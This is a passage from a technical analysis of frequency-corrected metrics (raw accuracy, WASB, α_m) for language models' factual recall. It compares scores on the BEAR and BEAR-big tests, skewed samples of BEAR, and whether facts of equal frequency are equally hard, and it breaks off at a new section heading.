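The last value assumes a typical frequency of 2,000 occurrences. Any typical frequency between 1,024 and 8,192 would give an α_m between 0.23 and 0.30. The model and its training are the same in every row, yet the highest α_m is more than three times the lowest. The shape of the curve alone causes this difference, but a researcher who got 0.08 from one test and 0.27 from another might conclude that the second has easier facts.

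The models' ranking can also change. On very frequent facts alone, the larger Llama model's α_m would be about 0.24, below the smaller model's 0.27, but this reversal comes from a small difference in accuracy that could be due to chance.

Most comparisons would involve less extreme tests. Between the two skewed samples from BEAR, which both included rare and frequent facts, α_m varied even less than WASB. Christoph and colleagues also fitted α_m at 42 points during each model's training, counting only the occurrences the model had seen by then. Counts grew about fourfold between the tenth point and the last, but α_m changed little in the later stages. This mildly supports the curve, since a badly wrong shape might have made α_m drift as the counts grew. But the model was also changing, which could have hidden a drift.

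Berk and colleagues argue that an imperfect statistical model can still be useful as the best approximation for the data at hand. α_m can summarise how several language models do on one test, because they are all tested on the same facts. To estimate its uncertainty, a researcher can repeatedly resample the facts with replacement, keeping each fact's frequency paired with the model's answer, and refit the curve each time. This shows how much α_m varies between tests with similar profiles. To find out how a different profile would affect α_m, the researcher has to change the mix of facts deliberately and refit the curve.

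### An S-shaped curve

The formula's basic limitation is that its curve never gets steeper. For the smaller Llama model, the first doubling of 1 + x adds 6 points of predicted accuracy, and the tenth adds 3. An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, can rise slowly at first, then steeply, then level off.

Smith and colleagues use such a curve in their study of scholarly references. They score each reference from 0 to 1 by multiplying its accuracy by its relevance to the topic, and fit

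score = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of model parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The main fit covers 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token and have between 1 and 405 billion of them. With 24 topics, that makes 384 combinations of model and topic. The topics range from school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32 works, to energy, with 8.6 million.

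Smith and colleagues motivate the sigmoid formula with superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another. A model recalls a concept when the concept's signal, which grows with frequency, is stronger than the interference, which falls as the model grows. Under this account, extra size and extra frequency can substitute for each other. Smith and colleagues do not claim to have derived the sigmoid from this account.

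With the fitted values, the predicted scores are as follows.

| Model size | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 1 million works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.81 |

The thousandfold increase in works adds 0.17 to the smallest model's score, 0.32 to the middle one's and 0.29 to the largest one's. Frequency therefore has less effect near the floor and ceiling of the curve. Curves of this shape match the pattern in the Christoph data better than curves that keep spreading apart, because they allow a larger model's lead to shrink on very common topics.

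Model size alone accounts for 42 percentage points of the 60% of variance that the sigmoid explains, and topic frequency adds the other 18. But a linear function of the same two variables explains 57%, so these data provide only weak evidence for the S shape. Some of the unexplained variance comes from differences between models of the same size. For example, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32, while Qwen3 8B with thinking turned off averaged 0.05. A formula that describes each model only by its size misses these differences, which a separate parameter for each model, like α_m, can capture.

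The number of works on a topic is also a poor measure of how often a model read about any one of them. A topic with ten times as many publications has many more papers to know, but each paper isn't necessarily mentioned ten times as often. In the fitted formula, making a model ten times larger has the same effect as multiplying the number of works by about 1,600. In Gu and colleagues' controlled experiments, where the researchers knew the frequency of each fact, a model ten times larger could learn facts only about 14 times rarer. The tasks differ, but such a large gap suggests that the sigmoid greatly understates the effect of fact frequency.

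The study also covers only English-language references and observes existing models without varying their training text. One author co-founded the service that checked the references, though the other four carried out the comparison with human judges. The fitted numbers therefore shouldn't be applied to BEAR, but the general shape of the curve could be.

### Features of a better curve

Psychometric functions offer a suitable template. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) gives the standard form, which in this setting becomes

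p(x) = g + (1 − g − k) × G(x)

where G is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 with the logarithm of frequency. One parameter of G sets the frequency at which recall is halfway up, and another sets how steeply it rises. The guess rate g is the floor, and the lapse rate k is the share of errors that remains even for very common facts, so the ceiling is 1 − k.

The fit should estimate the ceiling because models level off at different accuracies. The eight models in the Christoph study answered 79% to 89% of the most frequent BEAR facts correctly. Gaber and colleagues trained 360-million-parameter models on invented facts and found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model recalled Russian facts almost perfectly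 once more than 1,000 training documents contained both the subject and the object.

The floor depends on the format of the test. BEAR questions have between 5 and 60 possible answers, according to *Under the Influence* (2026), so a blind guess succeeds 20% of the time on some questions and less than 2% on others. A better curve could set g separately for each relation instead of starting at 12% for all. A stricter test can lower the floor. *Under the Influence* counts a fact as learned only if the right answer ranks first in all three of BEAR's wordings. With five options and independent guesses, a model would pass by luck less than 1% of the time.

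The curve must be able to rise steeply in the middle. In one experiment by Gu and colleagues, a 410-million-parameter model's recall rose from almost zero to 80% when the share of invented biographies in the training text increased from 30% to 40%, which meant each biography appeared only a third more often. In the formula of Christoph and colleagues, such an increase would cut the error rate by only about 3%, even with the highest fitted α_m.

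Real facts vary more than these biographies, even within a single bibliographic record. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* found that GPT-4.1 reproduced titles and first authors at lower citation counts than journal names and page numbers, and hardly learned publication years. If BEAR's relations differ in a similar way, a single curve for all of them will be flatter than the curve for any one relation, and its slope will depend on which relations the test includes. Fitting a separate midpoint for each relation would address this.

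A curve that jumps from no recall to full recall at a single frequency would be too steep, at least for a varied set of facts. In the multilingual study, the best single cut-off for predicting correct answers in English was 108 documents, which classified 82% of facts correctly. But the model answers about 80% of the English questions correctly, so predicting a correct answer every time would be almost as accurate.

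Estimating each extra parameter requires facts in the right frequency range. Only common facts can determine the ceiling, and BEAR has few of them. Since all eight models were trained on the same corpus and were given the same test, a joint fit could again share some parameters between them. Christoph and colleagues have published their frequency counts and code, so other researchers could fit an S-shaped curve to the same data and check whether its parameters stay the same when the mix of facts changes.

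## Testing the three metrics on skewed samples of one test set

To find out how much each metric depends on the mix of facts, Christoph and colleagues drew two samples from BEAR, one of mostly rare facts and one of mostly common ones, and scored the same models on both. A metric that doesn't depend on the mix should give each model the same score twice, apart from chance. Raw accuracy clearly changed the most between the samples. α_m changed less than WASB, but one pair of samples is not enough to show that it is the steadier metric.

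### The two samples

The experiment used the final versions of the eight Wikipedia-trained models described above. Each sample has 1,000 facts. Facts with fewer than eight occurrences make up 80% of the rare-heavy sample, 20% of the common-heavy sample, and 45% of BEAR as a whole.

Christoph and colleagues set the threshold at eight, the lower bound of the bucket that contains BEAR's median fact. They chose a threshold near the middle because an extreme one would put most of BEAR's facts on one side, and a sample with 80% of its facts from that side would look much like BEAR.

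They published the scores in a figure, rounded to two decimal places.

| Model | Raw accuracy, rare-heavy | Raw accuracy, common-heavy | WASB, rare-heavy | WASB, common-heavy | α_m, rare-heavy | α_m, common-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smaller | 22% | 33% | 23% | 19% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-2, larger | 25% | 38% | 24% | 24% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Llama, smaller | 26% | 37% | 26% | 26% | 0.12 | 0.11 |
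| Llama, larger | 28% | 41% | 28% | 29% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| xLSTM, smaller | 23% | 33% | 23% | 19% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| xLSTM, larger | 25% | 36% | 25% | 24% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mamba2, smaller | 25% | 33% | 25% | 21% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Mamba2, larger | 28% | 37% | 28% | 23% | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Every model's raw accuracy is 8 to 13 points higher on the common-heavy sample than on the rare-heavy one. The weakest models score 33% on the common-heavy sample, which is above the highest score on the rare-heavy sample, 28%. Between the samples, WASB changes by at most 5 points and the rounded α_m values by at most 0.01.

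### Why raw accuracy moves by about 11 points

The size of the shift in raw accuracy follows from the design. Let r be a model's accuracy on facts with fewer than eight occurrences and c its accuracy on the rest. Its expected raw accuracy is 0.8r + 0.2c on the rare-heavy sample and 0.2r + 0.8c on the common-heavy one. The difference is

(0.2r + 0.8c) − (0.8r + 0.2c) = 0.6 × (c − r)

For the larger Llama model, the bucket accuracies on all of BEAR give r = 24.4% and c = 42.7%. The expected shift is therefore 0.6 × 18.3, or 11.0 points, and the measured shift is 13 points. Averaged over the eight models, the expected shift is 10.7 points and the measured shift is 10.8. Individual models differ from their expected shifts by up to 2.4 points, which is consistent with the measured shift's standard error of about 2 points.

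The factor of 0.6 is the difference between the two samples' shares of common facts, 80% and 20%. With shares of 90% and 10%, it would be 0.8, and raw accuracy would shift by about 14 points. The size of the 11-point shift therefore depends on the shares chosen for the samples, and two real tests could differ by much more or much less.

A second pair of samples supports the formula. Christoph and colleagues illustrate the experiment with bucket counts and accuracies for a Mamba2 model on two samples that don't match their description. Each has 500 facts, with the 80/20 division at 64 occurrences instead of eight. A division at 64 would have moved the Mamba2 models' raw accuracy by about 19 points, so the scores in the table above can't come from these samples. In the illustration, the model's raw accuracy is about 34% on one sample and 53% on the other, a shift of 18 points.

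### Why WASB still moves

WASB has the same expected value in both samples. The threshold of eight is also a boundary between two buckets, so all BEAR facts in the same bucket had the same chance of entering a given sample. Each fact with 4 to 7 occurrences, for instance, had a 23% chance of entering the rare-heavy sample and a 6% chance of entering the common-heavy one. In both samples, the expected accuracy in each bucket is therefore the bucket's accuracy on all of BEAR, and WASB combines these accuracies with fixed weights.

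If a bucket included facts from both sides of the threshold, its facts would be more frequent on average in the common-heavy sample, so WASB would tend to be slightly higher there.

With no straddling bucket, the remaining movement comes from chance, mostly in buckets with few facts. The common-heavy sample has 200 facts that occur fewer than eight times. About 55 of these have a count of zero and no weight, so the other 145 or so carry 66% of the total weight. Only about 36 facts occur once, so one answer in that bucket changes WASB by 0.7 points.

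For the larger Mamba2 model, the standard error of WASB is about 2.5 points on the common-heavy sample and 1.8 on the rare-heavy one, so the difference has a standard error of about 3 points. The measured drop in WASB from 28% to 23% is therefore large but not surprising. Across the eight models, the average change in WASB, ignoring direction, was 2.4 points. If the expected change is zero and the standard error is 3 points, the average should be about the same (0.8 × 3 = 2.4).

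Four models lost 4 or 5 points, but these results are not independent because all the models answered the same questions. A few unusually hard facts among those that occur once would lower most of the models' scores together.

### Why α_m could have moved more

The design does not guarantee that α_m has the same expected value in both samples. The fitted curve is too low for very common facts, so a sample with more of them should raise α_m.

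The bucket accuracies on all of BEAR show that this pull is weak. For the smaller Llama model, with x₀ and L₀ fixed at their published values, the best-fitting α_m is about 0.101 for the rare-heavy mix and 0.105 for the common-heavy one. The expected shift is only 0.004 because both samples still contain facts from the whole range of frequencies. The measured value instead fell from 0.12 to 0.11, so chance, and possibly rounding, had more influence than the shape of the curve.

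Christoph and colleagues do not state whether they refitted x₀ and L₀ on each sample. This matters because a change in x₀ can partly offset a change in α_m, especially when most facts are rare. If they kept the values from the full test, the fitted curve could vary less between samples, and α_m would look steadier than it would for a researcher who had only one of those samples.

### A common yardstick

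Christoph and colleagues conclude that α_m varies least and is therefore the most reliable metric. But the size of a shift has to be judged against the range of the metric. α_m is an exponent, not a percentage, and its values for all eight models lie between 0.084 and 0.120. Their figure plots all three metrics on an axis from 0 to 1, where even the gap between the worst and best models' α_m would look small. Multiplying every α_m by 100 would make its shifts look larger than those of WASB without changing any comparison between models.

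Percentage changes don't solve the problem, because they depend on where a metric's zero is set. Subtracting the 4.7% accuracy of random guessing on BEAR from each score would leave the shift in raw accuracy at 10.8 points but make it a larger percentage of the score.

A better measure is the shift divided by the spread between models, here the gap between the best and worst of the eight on all of BEAR. Multiplying the metric by a constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change this ratio. A ratio of 1 means that switching samples moves a model's score as far as replacing the worst model with the best. On the full test, the correlation across models between any two of the three metrics is at least 0.97, so their spreads represent much the same differences in ability.

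| Metric | Average shift, ignoring direction | Spread between models | Shift divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 10.8 points | 6.4 points | 1.7 |
| WASB | 2.4 points | 6.2 points | 0.4 |
| α_m | 0.006 | 0.036 | 0.2 |

Christoph and colleagues reported the same order. Using the standard deviation between models as the spread gives ratios of 4.9, 1.1 and 0.5, in the same order. The ratios depend on which models a study includes. Eight small models with similar training have similar scores, and adding a much stronger model would increase the spread and lower all three ratios.

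Suppose one researcher scores a model on the rare-heavy sample, another scores a different model on the common-heavy sample, and they compare the results. Eight models allow 56 such comparisons. Raw accuracy is always higher for the model tested on the common-heavy sample, so it matches the models' order on all of BEAR in only 28 cases, no better than chance. WASB matches that order in 44 cases, with three ties. α_m matches it in 48, with six ties that may all come from rounding.

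Both corrections therefore work much better than raw accuracy here, but the evidence that α_m beats WASB is weak. The standard error of the shift in α_m is about 0.013 for the smaller Llama model, if x₀ is known. Chance alone would then produce an average ratio of about 0.3 for α_m and 0.4 for WASB. The measured ratios are 0.2 and 0.4, so α_m may have done a little better than usual in this draw. Rounding adds uncertainty, since the average shift of 0.006 comes from rounded values that changed by 0.01 for five models and not at all for three.

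### More extreme samples

Two tests with no overlap in fact frequency would be a much harder check of the metrics. The table gives the smaller Llama model's expected scores on two such tests, estimated from the published bucket accuracies. One test contains only BEAR facts with fewer than eight occurrences, and the other only facts with 64 or more. The WASB values leave out empty buckets, and the α_m values keep the published x₀ and L₀.

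| Metric | Fewer than 8 occurrences | 64 or more occurrences | Shift divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 21% | 61% | 6.3 |
| WASB | 22% | 44% | 3.6 |
| α_m | about 0.10 | about 0.15 | 1.5 |

WASB's guarantee no longer holds because the two tests share no buckets, so it averages a different part of the recall curve on each test. With α_m, the curve still connects the two ranges, and α_m shifts the least by a clear margin, but its shift is one and a half times the gap between the best and worst models. A researcher comparing two models across these tests could easily rank them in the wrong order with any of the three metrics.

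This calculation is a better reason to prefer α_m than the original experiment, at least for tests with little overlap. It also shows that the shift, though small between the 80/20 and 20/80 samples, isn't small for every mix of facts. When two tests share well-filled buckets, WASB has the advantage that its expected value doesn't depend on a curve having the right shape.

### What one pair of samples leaves untested

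Christoph and colleagues report one pair of samples, without error bars. Repeating the draw would take little compute, because the models have already answered every BEAR question. A researcher could draw a thousand pairs of samples from the stored answers and recalculate all three metrics each time. The average shift would show whether each metric depends on the mix, and the spread around that average would show how much the shift varies by chance. Changing the threshold and the 80/20 shares as well would show how much the samples can differ before each metric shifts substantially.

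The results may also differ for other models. Christoph and colleagues tested no models with more than a billion parameters and leave open whether their findings hold for larger ones. α_m could be more or less stable for larger models, depending on how closely their recall curves follow the fitted shape. All eight models were trained on the same corpus, so the experiment doesn't show how the metrics behave with other training text.

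A more basic limitation is that both samples came from BEAR. Within each frequency range, they are random draws from the same facts, so their facts are equally hard on average, and the equal-difficulty assumption was true by design. Christoph and colleagues state this assumption, but their experiment could not have shown it to be false.

Separately written tests offer no such guarantee. *ComparisonQA* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that questions can differ in difficulty as well as in the frequency of their entities. Suppose a second test had the same frequency profile as BEAR but harder facts, so that a model scored 5 points lower in every bucket. The model's WASB would also fall by 5 points, about 80% of the gap between the best and worst models. α_m would fall too if x₀ and L₀ stayed fixed. Neither metric can distinguish harder facts from a model that learns less from each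 occurrence.

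## Whether facts of equal frequency are equally hard

Both corrections work only if a model is equally accurate, at each frequency, on the facts of either test set. The skewed samples could not test this condition because both came from BEAR. Comparing BEAR with BEAR-big is a stricter test, since many of their facts and answer options differ. All eight models that Christoph and colleagues trained score lower on BEAR-big even after correction for frequency, and the remaining drop is comparable to the gap between the best and worst models.

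### The assumption and a stronger claim

Let p(x, d) be the probability that a model answers correctly about a fact of frequency x, where d stands for everything else about the question, such as its relation, the name it uses and its answer options. If q_T(d | x) is the share of test set T's facts of frequency x that have features d, the model's expected accuracy on those facts is

a_T(x) = Σ q_T(d | x) × p(x, d)

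where the sum runs over all values of d. The equal-difficulty assumption is that a_T(x) is the same for both test sets at every frequency. A stronger claim would be that p(x, d) doesn't depend on d at all, so that all facts of one frequency are equally hard.

Christoph and colleagues give both versions. They assume that facts are equally hard on average across test sets, then explain this to mean that only the training data and the model's sample efficiency affect the chance of a correct answer. Their two metrics need only the first version, because both metrics depend only on average accuracy in each bucket or at each frequency.

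Suppose two tests have the same mix of frequent and rare facts, but one asks which country a place is in and the other asks who directed a film. At each frequency, the model recalls the same share of facts in both tests. When it can't recall a country, it guesses from the place's name and is right 30% of the time. Film titles don't help it guess the director, so it scores higher on the country test.

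| Occurrences | Facts recalled | Accuracy, countries | Accuracy, directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 37% | 10% |
| 30 | 30% | 51% | 30% |
| 300 | 60% | 72% | 60% |

If a third of the questions come from each frequency, the model scores 53% on countries and 33% on directors. Any other fixed weighting of the frequencies still leaves a difference of 12 to 27 points. Curves fitted to the two tests would also differ.

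Suppose that both tests ask about countries and directors in equal numbers at every frequency. The model's accuracy is then 23.5%, 40.5% and 66% in both tests, so the equal-difficulty assumption holds even though countries are still easier than directors. A feature that makes some facts harder therefore distorts a comparison only if the share of facts with that feature differs between the tests at the same frequency.

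### Relations and names that give away the answer

*When Not to Trust Language Models* reports the correlation between accuracy and page views for each relation in PopQA. The correlation was strongest for directors, where accuracy rose clearly with the subject's popularity and larger models recalled more. For countries, accuracy was high and showed no trend with popularity in any of the three models plotted. Mallen and colleagues conclude that models often work out the country from clues in the subject's name. For relations with few possible answers, models also tend to give the most common one, such as red when asked for a colour.

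In EntityQuestions, accuracy on capital-city questions is high for obscure subjects, lower for moderately famous ones and high again for famous ones. It is high for obscure subjects because many of their names contain the answer. For example, the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce is Marseille.

These results use page views, so differences in fact frequency may explain some of the difference between relations. A text about a town usually mentions its country, while a text about a film may not mention its director. Gottesman and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the passages that mention both the subject and the answer. Their one-billion-parameter model learned some relations, such as screenwriters, much less well than others. The stage of training when it learned the most also varied by relation.

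Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, tried to separate recall from guessing. They examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, an older model with about 1.5 billion parameters, had completed correctly and that other researchers had treated as recalled. The model had probably relied on a shortcut for 510 of them (42%). For example, it might place Astrid Lindgren's birth in Sweden because her name sounds Swedish. This share is uncertain because the model may also have stored some facts it could have guessed.

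They found clearer evidence by asking about invented people, whom no training text describes. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the question. GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models confidently answered thousands of these prompts where the wording or the invented name suggested a particular answer. Confidence and consistency are therefore not enough to show that a model has stored a fact.

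Guessing from names can also lower a score. Wiland and colleagues found that Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters chose Turkey as the country where the wrestler Kazım Ayvaz died, but he died in Sweden. BEAR filters out names that reveal the answer, but not names that only suggest a nationality.

### Answer options, entity names and timing

In a multiple-choice test, the wrong options affect difficulty too. Abdallah and colleagues changed only the wrong options for each question. They had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers per question, then used page views to select three that were all more popular than the right answer in one version and all less popular in another. The table gives accuracy on 874 questions from MuSiQue, a test whose questions require combining several facts.

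| Model | Wrong options more popular | Wrong options less popular |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Popular wrong options lowered the scores of the two stronger models by about nine points, but did not lower those of the four smaller ones. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that famous but irrelevant options can be easy to rule out, which may offset a model's tendency to choose familiar names. They more strongly emphasize the correlation between a correct answer and the popularity of the chosen option, which reached −0.89 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. This correlation is weak evidence of a bias toward popular options, because every wrong option in that version of the test is more popular than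 the right one, so even random errors would make it negative.

Another version made "None of the above" the right answer. Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 41.0% with randomly selected wrong options to 3.2% in this version, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite's rose from 31.2% to 68.6%. So the options can change the ranking of models as well as their scores. BEAR reduces this problem by balancing its answers.

The name a question uses for its subject can also affect whether a model answers correctly. Nishida and colleagues tested 13 models on 15,888 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair were about the same fact, but one used the subject's standard name and the other used a different name. Changes in spelling or punctuation rarely affected whether the answer was correct. Larger changes more often made a difference, especially the use of initials, such as "NYT" for The New York Times.

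For these alternative names, accuracy usually depended on both the entity's total frequency and the name's own frequency. In OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters, the correlation with accuracy was 0.07 for the entity's frequency and 0.11 for the name's, each controlling for the other. A test that uses nicknames or initials could therefore be harder than one that uses standard names, even if the entities are equally frequent. The choice of names can't explain a difference between BEAR and BEAR-big, because both take their names from Wikidata.

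Facts of equal frequency may also differ in when they appear during training. Gottesman and colleagues tested their model on PopQA every 20,000 steps and counted how often each fact had appeared since the previous test. Among facts with the same count, the share that the model newly answered correctly varied between intervals and was highest in the last one. The model also stopped correctly answering 5.2% of the facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times, while it learned 8% of those that had appeared one to ten times.

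The form of the mentions had a smaller effect. Among very frequent facts, those the model answered correctly had a higher share of passages that referred to both entities by name, instead of calling one "he" or "the 47th president". The rarest facts showed no such difference, because nearly all their passages used explicit names. The findings on form and timing are both correlations, and a fact's earlier appearances may explain some of the effect of timing.

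The effects of timing and wording are strong evidence that facts of equal frequency are not all equally hard, but they need not bias a comparison between test sets. Christoph and colleagues shuffled their training text, so neither BEAR nor BEAR-big should have a larger share of facts that happened to appear late. Relations, guessable names and answer options are a greater concern for such comparisons because test writers choose them.

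### Scores on BEAR and BEAR-big

If the equal-difficulty assumption held for BEAR and BEAR-big, a model's WASB would be nearly the same on both. The table gives the scores of the smaller Llama model and the average shift across all eight models. As before, the spread is the gap between the best and worst models on BEAR. The last column repeats the ratios from the skewed samples.

| Metric | Smaller Llama, BEAR | Smaller Llama, BEAR-big | Average shift, eight models | Shift divided by spread | Ratio in the skewed samples |
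|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 31.0% | 18.2% | 13.0 points | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| WASB | 24.1% | 18.0% | 6.7 points | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| α_m | 0.103 | 0.079 | 0.024 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

WASB removes about half of the shift in raw accuracy. Chance is unlikely to explain the rest, because the two tests have thousands of facts in the buckets that carry most of WASB's weight. The standard error of WASB on BEAR is probably below one point.

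The ratio of 0.7 makes α_m look better than it should, because Christoph and colleagues fitted x₀ separately on each test. The higher x₀ on BEAR-big lowers the start of every curve from 12% to 8%, so part of the difference between the tests shows up in x₀ instead of α_m. If x₀ stayed at its BEAR value of 0.88, the smaller Llama model's α_m on BEAR-big would be roughly 0.06, assuming the published curve fits the model's answers reasonably well. The shift would then be about 1.2 times the spread, similar to the ratio for WASB.

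The fitted curves also show the difference at equal frequency. For a fact with seven occurrences, the smaller Llama model's curve gives an accuracy of 29% on BEAR and 22% on BEAR-big. At 100 occurrences, the figures are 45% and 36%. The curves underestimate accuracy on very frequent facts, but measured accuracy also differs there. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy on facts with 1,024 or more occurrences is 83.8% on BEAR and 80.2% on BEAR-big.

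Despite these shifts, the two sets rank models in nearly the same order when all the models are tested on the same set. Of the 28 pairs among the eight models, three change order under raw accuracy, two under WASB and one under α_m, which also produces three ties. All the reversals are between models that had similar scores on BEAR. Wiland and colleagues tested 22 other models on both sets, and only three of the 231 pairs changed order in raw accuracy. Stronger models lost more points but mostly kept their order, with accuracy on BEAR-big lower by about 6 points for the weakest of the 22 and 25 for the strongest.

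When one model's score on BEAR is compared with another model's score on BEAR-big, raw accuracy matches the models' order on BEAR in only 28 of the 56 possible comparisons among the eight models. WASB also matches it in 28, because its lowest score on BEAR, 21.7%, is above its highest on BEAR-big, 20.1%. α_m matches it in 31. In the skewed samples, where the equal-difficulty assumption held by design, WASB got 44 comparisons right and α_m got 48.

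The metrics could still separate models that differ much more than these eight. But if these eight took different tests, the differences in their scores would mostly reflect which test each model took.

### What makes BEAR-big harder

The two tests differ in several ways at once. BEAR has shorter lists of options and more familiar entities, and it leaves out 18 relations that could not supply a balanced set of about 150 facts. Wiland and colleagues also checked BEAR's answers and a sample of its subjects by hand. In relations where every subject has a different answer, they sampled at random from the subjects that passed the page-view filter.

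Longer lists reduce the benefit of blind guessing. Random choice gets 4.7% right on BEAR and 2.5% on BEAR-big. If a model either recalls a fact or guesses blindly, we can estimate the share it recalls as

r = (a − g) / (1 − g)

where a is its accuracy and g the chance of a lucky guess. Applied to the smaller Llama model's WASB, this gives 20.4% on BEAR and 15.9% on BEAR-big. The gap shrinks from 6.1 points to 4.5, assuming that the chance rate is similar in every frequency bucket. A model that can rule out some options gains more from a short list than this formula allows, so list length may explain more of the gap.

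Wrong or ambiguous answers could also contribute. Wiland and colleagues checked 100 facts from BEAR-big and confirmed 96, but about 11% had more than one correct answer among the options. A model that recalls 20% of facts would lose only about two percentage points even if it always chose a correct answer that the test doesn't accept on those questions. BEAR probably has fewer such cases, though they did not measure them separately.

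The mix of relations may also differ within each frequency bucket. Christoph and colleagues do not report accuracy by relation and frequency together, so the published results can't show how much this matters.

Counting errors could explain the difference in accuracy even if the facts are equally hard. BEAR-big contains many more rare facts, so a frequency bucket may receive more facts whose counts are too high. As the earlier example of miscounted facts showed, this lowers the bucket's measured accuracy. But the familiarity of BEAR's subjects could also make its facts easier. At the same fact frequency, a famous person probably appears in more sentences about other things, and these can help a model make an educated guess.

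The comparison therefore shows that models' accuracy can differ between these two tests even when the facts have the same counted frequency. It can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from the facts themselves. BEAR's facts make up 19% of BEAR-big. If models answer them equally well in both tests, the other 81% must be harder than BEAR-big's average suggests, and the measured shift understates the difference between BEAR's facts and the rest.

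A simple experiment would separate some of these causes. A researcher could score the BEAR facts twice, once with BEAR's lists of options and once with BEAR-big's. Any drop in score would come from the change in lists, because the facts, counts and models would be the same. The researcher could then compare BEAR's facts with the other BEAR-big facts in the same relations, using BEAR-big's lists for both.

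### Possible repairs

One remedy is to give a fixed weight to each combination of relation and frequency range, whereas WASB fixes weights only for frequency buckets. Two tests can contain the same overall proportions of relations and of frequencies and still produce different scores. In the thought experiment, suppose one test asks about countries that occur 300 times and directors that occur 3 times, and the other asks about countries that occur 3 times and directors that occur 300 times. Half of each test concerns countries and half its facts are frequent, but the model scores 41% on the first and 48.5% on the second.

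Dividing facts by both relation and frequency quickly makes the cells too small. With 60 relations and 15 frequency buckets, BEAR would have 900 cells, with fewer than nine facts in each on average. Three broad frequency ranges would give 180 cells with about 43 facts each, but frequencies within a cell would then vary widely. Empty cells are a more serious problem, as empty buckets are for WASB. In the example above, the two tests have no filled cells in common.

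Fitting a separate curve to each relation avoids these gaps, but it needs many facts per relation. BEAR has about 129. If each fact occurred about seven times, the standard error of one model's α_m for one relation would be about 0.03, almost as large as the spread between the eight models. It would be better to give each relation its own difficulty, shared by all models, and each model its own rate of learning. All eight models' answers would then help to estimate each relation's difficulty. This assumes that a relation is equally hard for every model. The "None of the above" results show that the same assumption does not always hold for question formats.

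Correcting for guessing would help if names cause much of the difference between relations. With a guess rate of 30%, the formula above recovers the true recall rates of 10%, 30% and 60% from the thought experiment's accuracies for countries. The blind-guess rate is too low because it doesn't include the help a model gets from names. A researcher could estimate a better rate by replacing each subject with an invented name from the same language, like those of Saynova and colleagues, and counting how often the model still chooses the original right answer.

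The method would miss guesses based on other facts about the real subject, such as the team an athlete played for. It also treats recall and guessing as independent. If a model recalls mostly facts it could have guessed anyway, the correction would remove too much from its score.

Matched pairs control for differences between questions more directly. Zong and colleagues built 283,455 question pairs, each with the same question about a frequent and a rare entity of the same kind, such as two universities. They define frequency by the number of relationships an entity has in DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Three reviewers checked 200 pairs and judged the question suitable for both entities in 95.5% of them.

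Frequency still affected accuracy when the question was held fixed. Without sample questions in the prompt, GPT-4o correctly answered 93.9% of the questions about frequent entities and 85.8% of those about rare ones. Llama 3 8B, which was given sample questions, scored 75.6% and 61.0%. These results support the conclusion from Kandpal and colleagues' comparison with human readers that harder wording does not explain the whole recall curve.

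Zong and colleagues added a second round to screen out guesses. A correct answer counted only if the model also had low uncertainty about the right statement when it was presented without the answer options. Llama 3's scores fell to 65.1% and 43.7%, which widened the gap from 14.6 points to 21.5. Some of the widening may come from how they measured uncertainty, though. For open models, they used the probability that the model assigns to a text, and rare names get a low probability even in statements that the model has learned.

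To compare two existing tests, a researcher would have to pair each fact in one test with a fact in the other that has the same relation, a similar frequency and an equally long list of options. This differs from holding the question fixed and varying the frequency. Matching discards facts without partners, so the result would apply only to the kinds of facts that both tests contain. Matched facts could also still differ in ways that nobody has recorded, such as how clearly the training text states each one. Estimating difficulty from the models' answers could capture those differences too.

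## Models whose training data are undisclosed

Most developers of leading models don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't compute WASB or α_m directly. A researcher could use counts from an open corpus instead, since Kandpal and colleagues found that facts rank in much the same order by count across different corpora, but both metrics also depend on the size of the counts.

If a fact appears 7 times in the open corpus and 70 times in a closed model's training text, the open-corpus count puts it in a bucket with a WASB weight of 0.819, while the true count would give it a weight of 0.041. Using open-corpus counts can also distort the estimate of α_m. Suppose a model has an α_m of 0.103 and its training text contains each fact in a group 1,000 times, but the open corpus contains each only 100 times. With x₀ and L₀ fixed, fitting the curve to the model's recall of these facts using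 the open-corpus counts gives an α_m of 0.154. The error of 0.051 is larger than the difference between the highest and lowest α_m among the eight models that Christoph and colleagues trained. Page views are too coarse to replace the missing counts.

Outsiders can still see which questions other models answer correctly. Researchers have used such results to sort questions into tiers of obscurity and to estimate each question's difficulty with item response theory.

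### Tiers of obscurity

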